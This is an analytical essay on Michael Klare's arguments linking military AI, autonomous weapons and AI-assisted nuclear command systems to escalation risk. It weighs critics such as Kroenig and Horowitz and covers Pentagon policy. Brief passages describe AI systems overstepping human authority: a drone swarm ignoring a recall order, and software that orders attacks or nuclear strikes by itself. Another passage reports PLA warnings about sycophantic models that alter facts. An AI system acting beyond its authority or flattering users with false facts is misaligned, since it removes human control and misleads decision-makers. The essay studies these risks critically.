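# Michael Klare on autonomous weapons, AI and nuclear escalation risk

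## Who is Michael Klare, and why does he connect military AI with nuclear war?

Michael T. Klare is an American scholar of war and military policy. Since 2018 he has argued that the way the great powers are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces could turn a conventional war between them into a nuclear one. Most of his argument concerns a war that moves too fast for people to follow, in which a frightened government mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. He also writes about machines that might one day launch missiles by themselves.

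Klare came to the subject of military AI and nuclear war late in his career. From 1985 to 2018 he was the Five College professor of peace and world security studies, a post shared by Amherst, Hampshire, Mount Holyoke and Smith colleges and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Security in Context's *Michael Klare* credits him with fifteen books. The better known ones are about conflict over oil and other resources, from *Resource Wars* (2001) to *The Race for What's Left* (2012). *All Hell Breaking Loose* (2019) is about how the Pentagon sees climate change and, like his work on AI, draws on the military's own statements. He is now a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a Washington organization that promotes limits on weapons. He is also secretary of its board, according to the association's *Michael Klare, Board Secretary and Senior Visiting Fellow*.

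Klare's tone changes with his readers. *Arms Control Today*, the association's journal, is for specialists. TomDispatch is a political commentary website, and *The Nation*, where Klare is defense correspondent, is a left-wing magazine that reprints some of his TomDispatch articles. Forum on the Arms Trade's *Michael Klare* lists articles for both specialist and general readers. In March 2023, *Arms Control Today* published his "Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment." That December, *The Nation* published his article on the Pentagon's hurry to field such weapons, which, according to the headline, "Is Going to Kill Us All." Klare expresses the same worry in both places, but he often qualifies it with "might" and "could" when writing for specialists, and that version is the fairer one to test.

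### The 2023 report

Klare (2023) makes the case most fully in *Assessing the Dangers*, which the Arms Control Association published that February. Each of its six chapters reworks an article that appeared in *Arms Control Today* between December 2018 and December 2020. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, had the idea for both the series and the collection. Klare added newer material, such as the Pentagon's 2023 budget request and the first year of the war in Ukraine, but the reasoning predates these additions. The AI he describes is mostly software that learns to recognize patterns, rather than the language models that armies have since begun to try out.

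Klare calls the report a primer that "aims to balance the scales." He thinks officials and Congress have talked at length about what the new weapons can do and very little about what could go wrong, so he sets out the dangers. He accepts that the weapons may have military benefits but largely leaves them aside. That is legitimate in a primer, but it means the report cannot settle whether a given technology makes nuclear war more likely on balance. Chyba (2020) points out in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that one invention can help in some respects and harm in others. Quantum encryption, for instance, might protect a country's warning systems from forged signals.

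The preface opens with Klare at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, where Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spent half an hour on the benefits of military AI. Klare asked whether Shanahan had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that nobody in the department was keener on AI than he was, "but there is one area where I pause," and that area was nuclear command and control. He said the technology was immature and would need a great deal of testing.

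Klare sees the exchange as typical of officials, who are both enthusiastic about weapons and anxious about them. He finds the same mix in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. Most of the report's 756 pages are about adopting AI faster, and four are about reducing the risk of escalation. Shanahan and Klare agreed that software should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but Klare also argues that keeping AI out of that decision will not be enough if everything leading up to it speeds up. Shanahan was cautious partly because the technology was immature, a reason that weakens as the technology improves.

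### From rivalry to nuclear use

Klare's argument depends on three terms. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Klare takes this largely from Chyba, a Princeton professor, who divides it into two parts. Crisis stability means that states don't use nuclear weapons deliberately, because they expect devastating retaliation, or accidentally, through false information or a breakdown in command. Arms race stability means that they have reason to avoid cycles of weapons buildup and counter-buildup. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict grows more violent, possibly to the point of nuclear use, without either side intending it. *Emerging technologies*, in Klare's report, are autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated; hypersonic missiles,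 which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight; cyberweapons; and automated command systems. He chose these four because they threaten both stability and human control, and because they were the closest to use in combat.

Klare's argument connecting military AI with nuclear war begins with rivalry. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow each cite the others' progress, real or supposed, as a reason to hurry, so they buy weapons before deciding what the weapons are for. His best evidence concerns hypersonic missiles. In 2020 an Air Force general, Mark Weatherington, acknowledged that the service had not settled on a combat role for the ones it was developing. Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, said the United States needed them "to match what our adversaries are doing."

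Once in service, such weapons speed up combat. Commanders then have more data and less time, so they rely on machines to sort sensor reports, interpret the enemy's intentions and propose a response, which hands the machines some of the decision-making. The line between conventional and nuclear attack also blurs, because all three powers plan to strike radars, missile batteries and command centers at the start of a war, and some of those sites serve nuclear forces as well. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this overlap "entanglement." Klare thinks the "firebreak," an older word for the gap that Cold War planners wanted to keep between conventional and nuclear war, is shrinking.

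A hypersonic strike on a command center could turn a conventional war nuclear. Suppose that, early in such a war, one side fires hypersonic missiles at the headquarters from which its enemy directs ships and aircraft. The attacker wants only to win the conventional battle. The defender has little warning and may not know whether the missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads, since some models, such as China's DF-17, can carry either. If the headquarters also handles nuclear orders, its loss looks like the start of an attempt to disarm the country. The defender's leaders launch their nuclear weapons because they fear losing them on the ground.

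In this example, fast missiles and shared headquarters are enough to produce the danger without any AI. On Klare's account, AI adds more speed beforehand and less human judgment at the moment when somebody ought to ask whether the attack is what it seems. The example also requires that the headquarters have a nuclear role, that the defender misread the strike, and that its leaders prefer launching to waiting. Klare does not estimate how likely any of these is, and he grants that probably no major power would start a nuclear exchange on purpose. His popular writing goes further. In The Nation's *Alexa, Send Nukes*, he suggests that as battles accelerate, it "may prove impossible" to keep automation from creeping into the launch decision itself.

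### The race with China

Klare has written at length about the rivalry between the United States and China, which drives the whole sequence. In *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex*, Klare (2024) reported from Camp Pendleton in California, where the Army had invited about 20 journalists, including him, to a day of briefings on an exercise called Project Convergence. About 4,000 people from the US armed services and six allied countries were testing whether AI and shared data could help coordinate their forces against a "near-peer adversary," which usually means China. Klare left convinced that the US military is "totally fixated" on war with China and determined to win it with AI, and that human control over weapons is shrinking fast. He also saw a new arms lobby forming, in which start-ups such as Anduril and Palantir were lending equipment to exercises in the hope of contracts, former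 officials were joining the investment firms behind such companies, and entrepreneurs were talking up the threat from China.

Klare's account is part solid reporting and part impression. Rehearsing the most dangerous war it can imagine is part of an army's job, and a day of briefings cannot show how much control people have over weapons in practice. His observation that hardly anyone raised the risk of nuclear escalation is more significant, because the exercise simulated a war between nuclear powers across the whole western Pacific.

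In *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, Klare (2025) shifted his focus from the Pentagon to the White House. He uses "Oppenheimer moment" to mean a time when officials release a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or putting safeguards in place. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and Klare applies it to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised to remove obstacles to the most advanced models. Klare writes that the big technology companies want to recoup their colossal spending on computing rather than cure diseases. He expects any American lead to be brief, because rivals can catch up fairly soon and probably for less money, though he never names China. The analogy is weakest on the question of rivals, because the American government still had one in 2025, whereas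 the scientists of 1945, as Klare recounts, kept working on the bomb after the defeat of Germany, the rival that had justified it.

Both articles are about Washington, and neither examines what the Chinese military is doing with AI. The evidence from 2026 supports Klare's argument more than it weakens it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the PLA wants AI in every domain of war, largely to make decisions faster. The requests include software to suggest targets, tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. PLA leaders also hope such software will make up for weaknesses in their officer corps. Most of the projects are small, with deadlines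 of three to six months, and none is a major weapons system, so they show that the PLA is interested in AI and experimenting with it, not that it has a finished arsenal. The extent of deployment is a state secret, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carries a Reuters investigation.

His prediction that rivals would catch up cheaply also has some support. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train military AI. PLA contractors also build on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as part of a push for what the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* calls domestically controlled, low-cost infrastructure.

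Chinese military writing, however, also expresses caution about AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. The number insisting that a human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a faster increase than in the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported that the same newspaper warned in June 2026 of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Lim treats the articles on command as evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to, not of what it sincerely believes, and contrasts them with the purges that have removed most of the generals on China's top military commission. An army short of experienced commanders has a strong reason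 to rely on software, even if its newspaper insists on human authority. Klare found the same mix of enthusiasm and anxiety in Shanahan.

Haste is now American policy. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting institution and to produce new technology at "wartime speed," The Nation (2026) reported. Klare's account of the companies needs more qualification, because in one case the pressure to go faster came from the Pentagon. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) noted that the Pentagon had awarded $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which fits his picture of an alliance between the military and Silicon Valley. But in March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Vision of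 Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

### Kroenig's objection

*Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig 2021) poses a harder challenge to the wider literature to which Klare's report belongs, though it doesn't cite Klare. Matthew Kroenig, a professor of government at Georgetown, complains that analysts imagine two identical nuclear-armed states and ask whether new technology would tempt either to attack. He argues that real states have different goals and so use the same technology differently, as bakers and arsonists do with fire. In his view, the United States and its allies like the existing order and would use better weapons to defend it, while China and Russia want to revise it and would use them to take territory. He worries that one of those two will attack a neighbor because it has, or thinks it has, a local advantage from new technology. The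 United States would then come to the neighbor's aid, and the regional war could turn nuclear. He wants the democracies to stay ahead in the technology and deny it to their rivals.

This criticism exposes a weakness in Klare's work. He does name countries, and he notes that the United States wants hypersonic missiles for regional war while Russia and China stress their nuclear role. But when he discusses motives, he describes China's 2019 defense white paper as the Pentagon's strategy "in mirror image," which is almost exactly the habit Kroenig criticizes. The Camp Pendleton article has the same gap. The exercise began with a Chinese-style assault on an island state, and Klare asks which island this might be, but not why China would attack it or what might dissuade China from doing so.

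Kroenig's own scenario for disaster nevertheless involves a conventional war between nuclear powers, which is where Klare's fears begin. Once missiles are flying, an officer watching a screen has little reason to care which government was satisfied with the status quo before the war. American restraint also doesn't help much if Chinese leaders don't believe in it because, as Chyba points out, stability depends on perception as well as fact.

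Kroenig's own reasoning gives grounds to question this remedy. He argues that clear superiority may be safer than parity, because wars often start when the two sides are unsure who is stronger. But AI is a poor basis for clear superiority because, as Chyba observes, an adversary is likely not to see a government's advances in it until they are used, and perhaps not even then. Kroenig himself accepts that new technology can make the balance of power more uncertain. If neither side can tell who is ahead, a policy of staying ahead looks much like the rivalry and haste that Klare's argument starts from.

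Kroenig's objection to the last step of that argument is stronger. He calls the choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them a false dilemma, because leaders in a crisis have many other options and launching is the most damaging. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a strike on a command center would naturally lead to nuclear use. But Klare's argument requires only that some leader, misinformed and short of time, might overlook the other options. Algorithms could make that more likely. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of responses that omit the more creative ones.

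## What does he object to in autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's rules for them?

Klare objects to autonomous weapons on legal and moral grounds that would hold even if nobody had nuclear weapons. He also thinks they could help turn a conventional war nuclear. A weapon that obeyed the laws of war might still set off a nuclear crisis, so the two concerns need separate tests.

### How the weapons work

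In the second chapter of his 2023 report, Klare describes an autonomous weapon as a drone aircraft, ship or ground vehicle equipped with sensors and software. The sensors scan the surroundings, and trained software sorts what they detect into classes, such as tanks or trucks. Other algorithms start an attack when an object of a permitted class turns up inside a permitted area. People set those limits beforehand, but the machine selects the specific target. Israel's Harpy drone already does a simple version of this. It circles over an area for several hours, looks for enemy radars and destroys them.

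The US Air Force's more ambitious "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that would accompany a piloted fighter and take on the most dangerous jobs, such as attacking radar stations or command centers deep in enemy territory. On April 29, 2021, a software system called Skyborg took control of a drone for the first time and flew basic maneuvers while people on the ground supervised. The Air Force wants Skyborg to eventually fly several drones at once with very little oversight.

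Klare calls autonomy a matter of degree. With the wingman, for example, new software can shrink the pilot's role without any change to the aircraft. He cites analysts at the Congressional Research Service, who wrote in 2018 that the United States might feel compelled to build fully autonomous ground weapons if an enemy's machines made human involvement impractical.

Klare treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which lets him include the Predator and the Reaper, drones that crews fly by remote control, in his tables of "autonomous weapons systems." These drones don't meet the Pentagon definition he quotes, because people still choose their targets, and Klare acknowledges that few weapons in service do. The tables are therefore a poor guide to how much the great powers have delegated to machines, though they describe those countries' drone fleets well.

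### The laws of war

The laws of war require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. Klare accepts that a machine might manage this in a large tank battle. But in many recent wars, fighters have used ordinary pickup trucks with mounted guns hidden under tarpaulins. Klare writes that a veteran might tell these trucks from civilian ones, but he thinks a robot is unlikely to.

The law also requires proportionate force. Klare gives the example of snipers in an apartment building where civilians live. The attacker has to weigh the value of stopping the snipers against the harm to everyone else inside. Better image recognition would not settle this question, because the answer depends on how the snipers are affecting the battle and how many people are at home.

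Klare also cites some evidence that the software is unreliable. Tesla's self-driving feature has caused accidents after years of testing, and in one laboratory experiment an image classifier repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. These cases show that such systems can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, but not whether an autonomous weapon would make more mistakes than a frightened soldier. Klare concedes that data from actual combat are scarce.

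He then asks who would be responsible if an autonomous drone's attack were a crime, since the person who launched the drone did not order that particular attack. This question rests on the principle that only a human being may decide to kill, because taking a life is a moral act that needs a justification. Opponents of the weapons support this principle by citing the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" even where no specific rule applies.

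Proponents reply that machines may learn to make the distinctions that the law requires. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the department's rules on autonomous weapons, gives a careful version of this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He thinks it is easier to prove that software can recognize enemy ships or planes than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant, and he counts an autonomous tank among the hardest weapons to build and test. He says responsibility lies with the commander who authorized the mission. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, traces autonomy in weapons back to the torpedoes of the First World War and thinks existing law can govern its newer forms.

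This reply is convincing for combat at sea and in the air, but much less so for combat in a city. The legal argument therefore supports limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons and against what, rather than the complete ban that many campaigners want. Klare's worry about responsibility still stands. A rule can make the commander answerable, but it is hard to blame someone for an attack that they neither intended nor could have foreseen, and such attacks will happen more often the more freedom the weapon has.

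Better software would not answer the moral objection either. Klare (2018), in his review of *Army of None*, retells a story from the book's author, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's rules in 2012. In Afghanistan, Scharre and his fellow soldiers saw a girl of five or six herding goats and heard her talking on a radio, evidently scouting their position for the Taliban. By Scharre's account, the law allowed them to shoot her, but they never discussed doing so. A machine that followed the law perfectly would have been allowed to shoot her. Scharre thinks engineers could in theory build machines that comply with the law, but he still wants humans to supervise them.

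The story shows soldiers at their best, and others have behaved far worse. It also has little bearing on a drone that shoots down another drone. But it shows that obeying the law is not always the same as acting rightly, and proponents who promise only that the weapons will obey the law have not answered the objection.

Neither argument has much to do with nuclear war. The targets that matter most for Klare's fear of escalation are radars, command centers and missile submarines. These are military targets, often with no civilians nearby, and a drone attack on one could be well within the law.

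### Three routes to nuclear use

In the 2023 report, Klare asks whether drones hunting a submarine armed with nuclear missiles might provoke its captain to launch the missiles before losing them. That assumes the captain has the means and authority to do so. His broader point is stronger. Nuclear powers rely on submarines and mobile launchers to guarantee that they could retaliate after an attack, because an enemy can't find them all. If swarms of drones could track these weapons, striking first would look more feasible. That prospect alone might lead governments to keep their nuclear forces on higher alert, which would make an accident more likely. Klare offers no evidence that drones can track these weapons yet. In his 2018 review he called such tracking almost impossible with existing technology, although he noted that leaders might act on the fear of it even if the drones were unreliable.

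Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, fears that swarms of autonomous weapons could arrive at tactics nobody planned, a danger he thinks both sides of the legal debate have missed. Some American strategists want swarms of scores or hundreds of machines that share data and change tactics together. A commander would give the swarm a goal, such as destroying every radar and anti-aircraft battery in an area, and the swarm would select its own tactics. Computer scientists use the term "emergent behavior" when simple parts interact to produce a pattern that none shows alone. Klare fears that such behavior could include an attack on communications sites that serve nuclear forces. He also wonders whether a swarm might ignore an instruction to return to base after losing contact with its supervisors.

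He has little evidence for this. He mentions "limited test data" on unconventional tactics but doesn't identify the tests. He also quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. Klare adds in brackets that this means emergent behavior, but the phrase could just as well describe two enemies' machines reacting to each other. He is also wrong that Washington had overlooked the problem. The Pentagon's 2023 rules, reprinted with commentary by Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*, require testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," though testing might not catch it.

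Klare's article also confuses surprise with disobedience. Swarms that choose their own tactics will probably surprise people, since that is much of their appeal, but nothing he cites suggests that they would exceed their limits. His scenario doesn't require disobedience, though. A swarm that followed its commander's order to destroy every radar in the area could blind an enemy's nuclear warning system if one of those radars was part of that system.

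In *The Race to Amass the Most Drones*, Klare (2023) describes how autonomous weapons could lead a government to use nuclear weapons deliberately, whereas most of his work concerns inadvertent escalation through malfunction or misunderstanding. He was responding to the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon plan to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with masses of expendable autonomous weapons. Klare expects China to field about as many. A war over Taiwan would then bring huge losses on both sides rather than a quick victory, as swarms destroyed whatever the crewed weapons had left standing. A government facing catastrophic defeat would be tempted to use nuclear weapons.

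His evidence comes from two 2022 war games that both began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played its game repeatedly under rules that barred nuclear weapons. China failed each time, with heavy losses on all sides. The Center for a New American Security allowed nuclear weapons in its game. The team playing China grew desperate as it lost, made nuclear threats and finally detonated a nuclear weapon off the coast of Hawaii as a demonstration.

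Klare acknowledges that neither game dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. The games support his claim that a losing nuclear power might use its nuclear weapons, but not his claim that drones would make this more likely. Cheap drones might even help the weaker side keep fighting with conventional weapons. The second game is still awkward for Replicator's supporters, because the Chinese team used a nuclear weapon because the Americans were winning, and the drones are meant to help the Americans win.

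### Directive 3000.09

American officials point to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, as a safeguard against misuse. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Horowitz explains that this does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does, and that the directive's drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop." He imagines a missile that uses AI to find its own target and cannot be recalled after launch. The commander who authorized force and the operator who fired the missile would both have exercised human judgment.

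Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon:

- allows appropriate human judgment;
- keeps to the time and area that its commander intended, or else breaks off or asks for new instructions;
- takes account of the risk to anything other than its target;
- has passed a legal review.

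This review process does not cover research and prototypes. It also exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need."

The January 2023 update kept the central requirement and the definition of an autonomous weapon from 2012. Scharre's commentary shows that it tightened some rules and loosened others:

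| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Substantially modified weapons | No clear rule | New review |
| Standard for testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons | Exempt if located with the people they protect | Exempt at a distance too |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if they target equipment |

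The exemption for uncrewed vehicles could be wide. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

The update also added a flowchart of the review process and a working group to guide weapons programs through it. Klare criticized this added clarity. He told Breaking Defense that the new text might sound like more regulation, but he thought its purpose was "to give a green light to commanders and project managers," who would now know what they had to do to get approval. A month later he made the same charge in the title of his *Arms Control Today* article, "Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment."

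Officials played down the changes. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, called them "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to a rule requiring the department to renew, revise or cancel its directives every ten years. In an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the policy as unchanged.

Klare was largely right about the directive's effect, and a later article by Horowitz supports him. In 2025 Horowitz complained that myths about the directive were holding back autonomous weapons, and he urged the Pentagon to make clear that the directive bans none of them. They disagree mainly about whether easier approval is bad. Horowitz argues that reviews build trust in weapons that deserve it. A clear procedure may also be safer than a vague one that nobody uses. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told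 Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review.

Another gap in the directive matters more to Klare's larger argument. The approval criteria don't require reviewers to consider whether a weapon that works exactly as intended might frighten a nuclear-armed enemy into escalating. Reviewers look for malfunctions, unlawful attacks and unintended targets, so they could approve a drone built to find and sink the right submarine.

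The directive appears to have survived the change of administration. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that it still governed policy, though President Trump's officials could revise or replace it, and Klare described it as official policy in March 2026. That July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions.

### Anthropic and the new command

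The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far outsiders would trust these rules. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed using AI to defend democracies but stood by the company's refusal to assist with domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senior Pentagon officials replied, in Klare's account, that they had no plans for such surveillance and that uncrewed weapons would always remain under human oversight. They also insisted that a private company could not restrict how the military used AI. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions the next day, and the blacklisting followed. As of March 2026, neither side had given way.

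Klare was most interested in what the dispute revealed about the military's plans for AI. He found it "telling" that Amodei was unwilling to trust the Pentagon, because many analysts fear that the directive's wording allows human oversight to be drastically reduced. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, calling the Pentagon's decision a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

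That is more than the decision proves. The Pentagon refused to let a supplier set its policy, which is reasonable for a government department, and it did not say it would build the weapons Amodei had ruled out. But its promise of constant human oversight goes beyond its written policy, which would permit Horowitz's missile that nobody can call back. If suppliers can't set limits, the main safeguard is the department's own directive, which it can waive.

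The department is meanwhile preparing to use such weapons on a larger scale. On September 30, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. That would put it on a level with the headquarters that run American operations in the Pacific and the Middle East. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Writing about Replicator in 2023, Klare observed that none of the major autonomous systems the Pentagon had paid for was in full-scale production. A command devoted to such weapons will want them in quantity, and the officials who conduct the senior reviews will probably have far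 more work than they did in the directive's first years.

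## How does he think AI in command systems could start a nuclear war?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapons but not the software that gives commanders information about events and suggests responses. Klare thinks this software deserves more concern than the weapons do. In *'Skynet' Revisited*, Klare (2020) explains how it could lead to nuclear war without having the authority to launch anything. The title refers to the computer in the *Terminator* films that controls America's nuclear weapons and turns them on humanity, though Klare says no Pentagon plan resembles it. He expects people to make the final decision but fears that machines will do most of the work leading up to it, assessing the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the responses.

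### From thirty minutes to five

Klare focuses on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn the president of an attack and transmit a launch order. During the Cold War, they gave leaders as much as 30 minutes to assess a warning of intercontinental missiles. Klare thinks this time kept the era's many false alarms from causing a catastrophe. But some newer missiles can reach a radar or command center in as little as five minutes. Satellites, radars and aircraft also send more data than any staff can read.

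The comparison is a little misleading because the five minutes apply to shorter-range missiles aimed at targets near the fighting. Intercontinental missiles still take as long to arrive as they always have. Regional commanders therefore face the time pressure first, and the president faces it only if the targets also matter to the nuclear forces.

The Pentagon hopes to manage speed and overload with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a project to link sensors, computers and forces in one network. Klare expects it to condense sensor data into summaries at first, and later to include decision-support systems. The Congressional Research Service said in 2019 that such systems might offer commanders "a menu of viable courses of action."

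JADC2 is mainly for conventional forces, but in 2020 Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it and NC3 "are intertwined" and that each has to inform the other. Conventional and nuclear forces would then be entangled through shared information as well as through the shared radars and headquarters that worry Acton. For example, JADC2 software might mistake a routine movement of Chinese missile launchers for preparations to fire. Even if the two systems were separate, this could lead a regional commander to make a bad decision. If they were linked, the nuclear staff would also see the false assessment and might raise the alert level, which China would notice.

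Klare infers that data on conventional operations will flow into NC3 automatically and could change its assessment of the nuclear threat. Hyten did not describe this, and he also said that some parts of NC3 would have to stay separate "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business." Klare's fear is still reasonable, given that the system is being designed.

### Petrov's night

Klare gives several reasons to distrust the software. It can fail in ways nobody foresees or can explain, and an enemy can hack it or "spoof" it with false signals. It cannot judge intent, so it may treat a normal rotation of troops as the start of an attack. The only wartime uses of nuclear weapons it can learn from are the two bombs dropped on Japan, and war games can't show how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

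People who use these systems are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgment or other evidence. Klare cites a 2018 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organization, said commanders would probably rate an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. This bias makes the lack of data more serious. People can learn from experience how far to trust a weather forecast, but nobody will have seen nuclear decision software handle a real attack.

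Klare's example of good human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a computer reported an American missile attack. Petrov waited before informing his superiors, then told them, correctly, that he believed it was a computer error. A modern decision-support system would have improved some parts of that night and made others worse.

The alarm came from an automated system that had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Better software might have rejected the signal. Klare acknowledges that some analysts think AI could distinguish false warnings from real ones. His objection about missing data is weaker here, because the Cold War produced plenty of false alarms to learn from. But the software would also have to recognize new kinds of false alarms, which the Soviet system failed to do.

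Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with so few. Klare writes that machines are incapable of such doubts, which is too strong. A programmer could turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule, and software can attach a probability to a warning. Knowing the political context also doesn't always make people calmer. Relations between the superpowers were tense that September, and an analyst who gave this more weight might have thought an attack more likely.

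Automation could have done the most harm after that. A network that sent the warning to every command post at once would have made Petrov's delay useless. Soviet leaders might then have received a list of retaliatory strikes from software that treated the attack as real. They could still have asked whether it was, but they would have had only minutes.

The episode is a good argument for keeping someone between the sensors and the leaders with the time and authority to dismiss a warning. It isn't an argument against better sensors, and it doesn't show that people are reliable, since another officer might have passed the alarm on.

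### Automated retaliation and flash war

In a 2019 commentary that Klare quotes, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin drew the opposite conclusion from the loss of warning time. They argued that American leaders might not be able to respond fast enough, so the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. Shanahan rejected the idea outright.

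Some evidence suggests that automation can strengthen a threat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked people to judge nuclear threats. Threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave humans less control. An enemy may hope that a president will hesitate to retaliate, but cannot expect a machine to hesitate.

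The same feature makes a false alarm more dangerous, because nobody may be able to stop the response. A system built to respond before the missiles land has only its sensors to rely on. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Russian media say still exists, had more safeguards. It was supposed to act only if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with Moscow, so sunlight on clouds would not have triggered it. Even then, it alerted officers, who could launch without further orders.

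Klare fears that if several countries automate their command systems, they could set off a "flash war," a term he takes from Scharre. The idea is modeled on the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive the American stock market down by about 10% before people could intervene. In a flash war, one country's software misreads an enemy's movements as preparation for an attack, and other computers order preparations to retaliate. The enemy's software detects these preparations and responds in the same way, and the escalation continues until it ends in nuclear war.

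The analogy depends on how much authority the software has. Trading algorithms can buy and sell by themselves, but a nuclear flash war requires computers that can at least put nuclear forces on alert without human approval. Klare doesn't show that any country plans this. A flash war between swarms of conventional drones is easier to imagine, and it could leave frightened people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

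### Robot generals

In his popular articles, Klare describes machines as having more power. He warned in The Nation in 2018 that automation might gradually extend to the launch decision, though he thought it could be decades before machines replaced people in critical military decisions. But he also quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would have to decide how to compete.

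In *The Pentagon's Next Project*, Klare (2020) calls automated systems that would direct battles "robot generals." He imagines an accidental clash between American and Chinese warships off Taiwan. The two governments might normally negotiate a ceasefire, but JADC2 detects what it interprets as an imminent threat and launches an all-out attack before they can. In a larger war, it might mistake enemy movements for nuclear preparations and order a preemptive nuclear strike. Klare thinks such mistakes are likely because officers would train the software on worst-case scenarios. In a 2023 version, published in The Nation as *The Future of AI Is War*, the fighting starts in the South China Sea or near Taiwan. JADC2 orders the bombardment of bases in China, and when China hits back, the system decides to use tactical nuclear weapons.

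In both stories JADC2 gives the orders, although *'Skynet' Revisited* had explained that the Pentagon did not plan this. In the exercise Klare cites as evidence, which the Army held in Germany in August 2020, one program picked targets from satellite images and another matched weapons to them, but commanders still chose whether to fire. Klare suspects that in a real war commanders would leave everything to the machines. That is plausible for an artillery officer with hundreds of targets to approve, but a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would have only one decision to make and strong reasons to question it, though perhaps not enough time.

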